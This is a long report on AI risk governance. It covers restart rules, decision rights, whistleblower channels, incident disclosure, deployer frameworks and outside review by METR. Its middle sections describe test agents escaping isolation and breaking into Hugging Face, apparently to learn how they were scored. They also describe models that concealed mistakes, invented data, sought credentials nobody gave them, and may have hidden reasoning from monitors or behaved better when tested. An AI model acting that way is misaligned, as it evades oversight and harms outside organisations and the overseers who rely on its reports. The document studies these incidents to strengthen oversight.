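To restart, Larkspur has to meet conditions it chose before the tests. One might be that the model makes no attempt to break out in 300 varied tests. That would give Larkspur 95% confidence that the model tries to break out less than about 1% of the time under those test conditions, but it would not show that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. The head of safety and the board must both agree to the restart. Larkspur publishes the reasons within a week, along with any condition it waived.

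Larkspur may reconsider its filters against misuse after a competitor's release, but if it stopped work because it couldn't control its own model, it never resumes because of such a release.

Larkspur also needs enough money to follow the rule. If it would run out of cash after six weeks without a new product, it can't credibly promise to stop for three months. It should keep a reserve large enough to cover the longest stop it has promised, and tell investors what the money is for before they buy shares.

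## Assigning responsibility and reporting what goes wrong

Larkspur's stopping rule requires both the head of safety and the board to agree before a model restarts. That helps only if both are free to refuse and somebody tells them when things go wrong. A plan therefore has to name who proposes, challenges and makes each decision, and who can block it. It also has to give staff a safe way to report a breach.

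### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a model, ask for more tests of its safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. When the group needs a final decision, its chair makes it. Under OpenAI's framework, the group only advises the leadership, and it should keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

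Anthropic gives more power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for implementing it and interprets unclear passages. The officer seems to have a veto over the joint decisions, since they need both people's approval. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree or who can dismiss the officer. The veto would have little force if the chief executive could replace an officer who used it.

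Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust three new powers. The Trust can demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers help the Trust learn of a bad decision but not stop it. The chief executive and the officer normally approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Trust. The Trust's strongest power is still its role in choosing directors.

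| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Safety staff | Experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Challenges it | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone he chooses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must also approve | Nobody | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
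| Can step in afterwards | The board can reverse the decision | The Trust can demand an outside review |

Neither company needs approval from outside its management for an ordinary release. Anthropic does more to ensure that others see the evidence. At least 200 of its employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, while OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

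OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also names the legal entities that answer to regulators. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible under California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU Code, and the Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. From this, a regulator can tell which company to fine but not which person should have noticed that a safeguard was off.

### Three lines

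Banks and other regulated businesses often divide this work into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version of the model in 2020. The first line is the teams that do the work and own its risks, such as a bank's lenders. The second line, risk and compliance staff, sets limits and challenges the lenders. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that executives can't suppress its findings.

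Larkspur could use the model to prevent a failure like Anthropic's, where one setting turned off the weapons filters for contractors.

| Line | Job at Larkspur | What it does about the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product teams | Run the tests and operate the safeguards | Name an owner for the setting and record every use of it |
| Risk team, under the head of safety | Sets standards and can object to a release | Compares the list of routes to the model with the list of filtered routes |
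| Internal audit, reporting to the board | Checks the other two | Picks ten routes at random and sends a test message down each |

OpenAI and Anthropic fit the three lines model imperfectly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but the leadership it advises also appoints it. OpenAI's frameworks mention legal and compliance reviews but not an internal audit of safety decisions that reports to the board. Anthropic commissions an outside check of its procedures roughly once a year, which serves as a third line. But its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, interprets the policy and also receives complaints that someone has broken it.

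The three lines have a mixed record in banking. In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI company could easily repeat this by hiring a risk team and then overruling it at every launch. Larkspur should give its risk team direct access to the board and keep the team's bonuses independent of release dates.

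### How staff can report a breach

These structures work only if bad news reaches them, and the people who know first are often junior. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers the safety and social effects of the company's technology as well as ordinary misconduct, and lets staff report anonymously. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, welcomed the policy's separate category for safety concerns, which includes examples such as violations of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in red-teaming. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case. The retaliation check is a good idea because retaliation often comes later. AIWI couldn't tell whether the experts who review safety reports would come from inside or outside the company.

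Anthropic's channel is narrower. In a review of an earlier edition, AIWI stressed that the channel covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. The channel did seem open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees. Anthropic expanded it in February 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

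Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can choose who receives a report, and one option must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

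### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 makes some of these arrangements legal requirements. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large developer must have an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief its board every quarter.

The law protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a violation of the law, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Five invented cases at Larkspur show why this difference matters in practice.

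| Who reports | What they report to the Attorney General | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales engineer | Larkspur hid a critical safety incident | Yes |
| Safety tester | The model could help to kill thousands, but Larkspur has broken no law | Yes |
| Sales engineer | The same danger | Probably not |
| Safety tester | A danger of about 40 deaths, with no law broken | No, because it falls below the law's threshold of more than 50 |
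| Contract red-teamer | Any of these | Probably not |

To be protected, a person must also have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who goes to a newspaper gets no explicit protection, even in an emergency.

LawAI sees one advantage in the narrow group, since the people closest to a risk are likely to make better-informed reports. Courts might also read "covered employee" broadly enough to include most safety or security staff, but an engineer deciding whether to risk her job can't rely on how a court might rule years later.

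Excluding contractors is harder to defend, because developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Contractors were also the ones using Anthropic's unfiltered models, so they were well placed to notice the problem.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill. Tech Policy Press published a similar criticism, warning that the limits might discourage employees with reasonable concerns. It did praise the secure channel and the requirement to post workers' rights in the workplace.

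The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of its usual safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the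 attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing who was behind it, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date |
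| By 31 July | OpenAI discloses that the models reached more outside organisations than it first reported |
| 18 August | OpenAI admits that its monitoring was not running on the model that escaped |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six other incidents and a new reporting procedure |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Fortune (2026) took the dates of the attack from Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. Hugging Face itself caught and contained the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

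Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the weekend of 11 July until OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident. At the end of July, the public still lacked key dates, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had taken ten days to notice the incident or had noticed it early and kept quiet. Slow detection would call for better monitoring, while a delay in reporting would call for a stricter reporting rule. Any company that discloses an incident should therefore give the dates when the incident began, when somebody first noticed it, and when the company told the people affected.

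The details came out slowly and under pressure. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. A week later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed the news that the models had also entered customers' environments on other companies' AI infrastructure. Some of this delay is normal, because investigations take time and early statements are often wrong. But the affected customers needed a warning long before a finished report.

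SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for requiring a report is that the models deceived OpenAI, and the company could argue that the law's exception for tests applied. The EU Code's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better.

### Who was responsible?

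Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was off because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that guardrails the company already used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI wasn't using those guardrails where its agents were most dangerous.

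OpenAI's decision rules help explain how that could happen. Under them, the Safety Advisory Group reviews each *deployment* the framework covers, but an internal test with reduced safeguards doesn't clearly count as a deployment. Under the three lines model, the team running the test would have owned the risk, and would have needed someone outside the team to agree before starting it without monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and plans to centralise its incident response.

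California is suing to hold OpenAI responsible, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Pachocki's explanation could help either side. OpenAI can say that it didn't foresee what the model would do, while the state can answer that a developer testing a model's hacking skills should expect it to hack. The finding about existing guardrails seems more useful to the state, because it suggests that the attack could have been prevented. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

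### A procedure for incidents the law doesn't cover

OpenAI was slow to disclose another case, in which its agents had filled a German wiki. It confirmed its role only after the incident had become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. It also notes that the incident fitted neither of the EU Code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases.

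OpenAI published the procedure on 16 September, together with the six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials nobody had given them and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. The company promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

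This is an improvement, and no law required it. OpenAI also says it will lean towards disclosure when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. But the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track because it involved another company, so neither deadline would have applied. OpenAI may publish an initial notice in such cases but doesn't have to. Senior leadership also has the final say on appeals, and it has the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure.

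Larkspur could copy the procedure with two changes. If it found that its models had entered an outside organisation's systems, it would warn that organisation within 24 hours, even if it knew nothing else. It would also let an employee whose appeal failed take the case to a board member.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened partly because models had improved faster than the company expected and partly because of "things internally that we can change and improve". Many security experts put more weight on the internal problems, arguing that basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents.

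### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed four of its own incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic blamed both the configuration and the models' behavior. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Naming both causes makes it possible to assign each one to the people who can address it. The team that runs the tests can correct a network setting, while the people who train the model have to deal with recklessness.

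Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Four developers made similar mistakes in one summer, so a shared rule would probably do more good than separate apologies. The rule might require a second person, from outside the testing team, to confirm that a test is isolated before it begins.

### When outsiders say a company broke its plan

Many accusations about published plans concern late paperwork. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them, and the dispute could go no further because the commitments carried no penalty. Since January 2026, it has been illegal for a large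 developer to release a new frontier model in California without the required report, so calling the release experimental would be a riskier defence.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more serious complaint. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cyber ability, a level the framework links to safeguards against a misaligned model. The Midas Project argued that those safeguards were missing.

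OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. Its tests had found no such autonomy in the model, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. No public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed.

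OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged that it had complied, and the public learned of the interpretation only after somebody complained. Five months later, agents that OpenAI wasn't monitoring broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards against misaligned models are meant to prevent this kind of danger.

Every plan contains sentences that turn out to be unclear. When Larkspur finds one, the risk team should record its interpretation before the release that depends on that sentence, and the company should publish the interpretation with the system card. If the launch can go ahead only under the looser interpretation, the board should have to approve that interpretation.

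## Plans for organisations that use AI but do not build it

Most organisations that need an AI plan are deployers, which buy a model or software built on one. Deployers know things the developer doesn't. A benefits agency, for example, knows who its claimants are and how a stopped payment affects a family.

Suppose Oakmere, an invented public benefits agency, receives 100,000 claims a year. It buys a tool, built on Larkspur's model, to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The vendor promises that the tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the tool will flag 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. About three-quarters of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong, so Oakmere's plan deals mostly with what happens to them.

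### Four functions and one claims tool

Many American organisations start from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. The functions aren't a checklist, and organisations don't have to carry them out in order. NIST is now revising the framework.

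To **govern**, Oakmere makes its director of benefits responsible for the tool and gives her the power to switch it off. Oakmere also keeps a list of every AI tool its staff use. Its contract requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, because a new version could flag different people.

To **map** the risks, Oakmere writes down what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could hurt them. For example, a wrongly flagged claimant might wait four weeks for rent money. Larkspur's system card is little help here because it covers tests on biology and hacking, not benefit claims.

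To **measure** them, Oakmere runs the tool on 5,000 old claims that its staff have already decided. The tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants overall but 9% of those who sent translated documents. The old decisions identify only the fraud that somebody noticed, so Oakmere also investigates 2,000 claims that the tool did not flag. If the vendor's figures are right, about nine of these will be fraudulent, so finding thirty would mean that the tool misses far more fraud than the vendor promised.

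To **manage** them, Oakmere rules that a flag may never stop a payment by itself. A staff member reviews each flagged claim within five days. At half an hour each, 6,500 reviews take 3,250 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Oakmere has to fund these before it switches the tool on. It won't use the tool on translated documents until the vendor has fixed the gap. It also keeps its old procedure ready in case the model becomes unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June.

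The NIST framework would have let Oakmere choose much weaker answers. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, and nobody checks whether an organisation has followed it.

### What an ISO certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside certification body can audit the organisation against these requirements, and normally checks every year whether it still meets them.

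A certificate is useful evidence that somebody is in charge and that the procedures exist in practice, so Oakmere might reasonably prefer a vendor that has one. But the auditor certifies the vendor's management system, not the tool. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its tool wrongly flagged 9% of people with translated documents, provided it had a proper process for assessing and handling such problems. The vendor also chooses which parts of its work the certificate covers, so Oakmere should read the scope statement first. The certificate provides no information about how Oakmere's own staff treat a flag.

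### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government goes further by scoring the risk. Its departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. If Oakmere were a Canadian department, its risk answers might score as follows.

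| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Oakmere's score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |

Oakmere's raw score is 54% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, high impact, before mitigation. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher.

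The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, appeals, privacy and similar matters, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that gets at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its raw score. Oakmere gets 62 points, just over 80%, so its score falls from 92 to 78.2. That is 46% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level II, moderate impact. With 61 points, it would have had no deduction and stayed at Level III.

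The level determines what the department has to do. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers before development, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Others become stricter as the level rises. Under the 2023 edition of the directive behind the questionnaire, a Level II system needed a review by at least one qualified expert and a plain-language notice to the public, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, the department's most senior official had to approve the system and a person had to make the final decision, so a difference of one mitigation point could have determined whether a person had to consider a claimant's case.

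The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps to prioritise work on benefit claims gives a low raw score of 30, which put the tool at Level I. At that level it needed no peer review or public notice. That may be fair for a tool that sorts a queue, although claimants placed near the back could wait longer.

The scoring has two weaknesses. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the deduction without scoring any points for consultation. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. If Oakmere's vendor refused to answer three data questions worth eight points in total, the raw score would fall to 84, or just under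 50%, and the tool would drop to Level II without any mitigation. Oakmere should instead score an unknown risk as the worst case until the vendor answers.

The questionnaire's great advantage is that departments must publish the results, so a claimant's lawyer can read what a department believed about its tool. Departments complete it when design begins and again before the system goes live, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change.

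### The minimum for American federal agencies

The US federal government uses a definition rather than a score to identify high-impact AI. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) director Russell Vought (2025) calls AI high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that certain uses meet this definition when AI is a principal basis for the decision. These uses include deciding who gets benefits and detecting fraud in government services. Having a person check the output doesn't by itself exempt a system.

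Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. If Oakmere were a federal agency, it could meet them like this.

| Minimum practice | What Oakmere could do |
|---|---|
| Test before use | Run the tool on old claims, even if the vendor won't reveal how it works |
| Assess the impact | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely harms; have an uninvolved colleague review them; get a signature from the person accepting the risk |
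| Monitor | Check error rates every month and after each change of model |
| Train the operators | Teach reviewers that most flagged claims are honest |
| Provide human oversight | Let reviewers overrule the tool, and let the director switch it off |
| Offer appeals | Give claimants a prompt review by a person |
| Take feedback | Ask claimants and staff what goes wrong, and use the answers |

The signature is probably the most useful requirement, because people read a document more carefully when their name will be on it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

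Agencies can avoid the required practices in three ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilot projects are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration", though the memorandum sets no numerical limit for either. An agency can also decide that a system on the list of those presumed high-impact isn't high-impact, if an official explains why in writing. Claimants can't enforce any of these rules because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

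### How federal agencies did

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most compliance work of the agencies whose numbers FedScoop reported. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA told FedScoop that it had proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

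Other agencies reduced their workload by reclassifying systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the practices. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since general office software is rarely the main basis for a decision about somebody's rights. But reclassifying a system is easier than testing it, so agencies that are short of time have an incentive to reclassify.

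Five departments had neither answered FedScoop nor published updated inventories: Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take. The department was partly shut down at the time, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

This was a press survey rather than an audit. Neither a completed field nor a missing inventory proves whether a department followed the practices. But without the missing inventories, the public couldn't check some of the uses most likely to harm people.

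### What Europe will require, and when

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on deployers of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and those that employers use to choose between applicants. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for benefits and hiring systems now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products.

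From December 2027, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must check that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. A public body such as Oakmere must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system.

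A deployer that adapts a model can take on the much heavier duties of a provider, the company that builds the system. If Oakmere bought a general-purpose chatbot and set it up to decide benefit claims, it would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Oakmere would then count as the provider under the Act. An organisation should work out whether its plans would make it a provider before its staff start experimenting, because a few paragraphs of instructions to a chatbot might be enough to do so.

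The delay gives deployers sixteen more months to prepare, but claimants will go without these protections for just as long.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest public record of what happens when a law makes deployers check their own tools. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law doesn't forbid employers from using a biased tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

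*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and some may have sent notices to applicants privately. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that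 comply but can't tell which of the others had to.

### What the published audits leave out

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this tool looks acceptable by that standard.

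Now suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, it advanced 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.6. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much missing data could change the result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was still 28%.

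Of the 116 audits collected, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Just over half reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits used invented test data. In one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats real people. Employers could also publish results based on other companies' applicants, with little or no data from their own hiring.

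The published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because an audit with bad results could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case for much more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

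### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could identify employers that had ignored the law entirely.

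Waiting for complaints didn't work either. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

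The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews. But it declined the change that would matter most, a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

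Enforcement may be getting tougher. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

New York City has had trouble listing its own AI tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers another audit by the comptroller and notes that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

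### Deciding which tools the plan covers

An employer in New York can avoid an audit by describing its software as one factor among many, and a federal agency can avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a tool isn't a principal basis for its decisions. Oakmere's managers will face the same temptation to say, perhaps sincerely, that the claims tool only advises the reviewers.

Oakmere can check this against its own records. Only about a quarter of flagged claims should be fraudulent. If reviewers uphold 90% of the flags, either the tool is far better than the vendor promised or the reviewers are accepting its flags without proper checks. To find out which, Oakmere could add 200 claims it knows are honest to the reviewers' pile, marked as flagged. If the reviewers reject many of them, the tool is making the decisions, and the plan should treat it as the decision-maker. Oakmere must correct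 those test decisions before they affect anyone's payments.

An organisation's list of AI tools should also include the ones it has decided not to assess, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. Once a year, someone from another department should pick ten of these unassessed tools and ask the staff who use them what they do with the output.

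## Having outsiders check a company's risk assessment

At Oakmere, someone from another department can question the list of unassessed tools. A frontier developer needs a reviewer from outside the company, because most of the people who understand its evidence have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the model going ahead. An outside reviewer has fewer conflicts of interest but sees only what the company hands over. A developer such as Larkspur therefore has to settle five things with its reviewer before the work begins.

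| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Larkspur picks the section to review | The reviewer picks the questions, and Larkspur can't drop one midway |
| Access | The finished report | The unredacted report, raw test data, the models and staff to interview |
| Payment | A fee that Larkspur can decline to renew | No fee, or a fixed one that a third party holds from the start |
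| Right to publish | Larkspur must approve the text | The reviewer publishes on a set date, whatever it finds |
| Redactions | Larkspur removes what it likes | Larkspur removes only agreed kinds of information, and the reviewer explains whether each gap matters |

METR's early work with AI companies had few of the stronger terms. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the non-profit asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. Its later reviews of Anthropic had stronger terms.

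### The October 2025 pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of raw data from alignment tests, and it interviewed key employees.

METR began with an assurance checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on and that Anthropic had to confirm. It followed up on some of the answers and asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. This is a good use of a reviewer's limited time, since a false assumption can make an argument fail even when its reasoning is sound. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

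Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction was relevant to a point on which the two disagreed. METR found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, so readers could trust that nothing else had been removed.

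METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might pursue a bad aim "instinctually", without writing it down in the reasoning that monitors read. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. But METR warned that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

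### Two conclusions METR accepted and an argument it didn't

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages left out of the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

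The May review was harsher about the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that it covered, which argued that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. The central survey of 16 employees was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and it asked for judgements that people are known to make badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person makes up 6% of the sample. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could automate all of it.

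METR still agreed with the conclusion, because new evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

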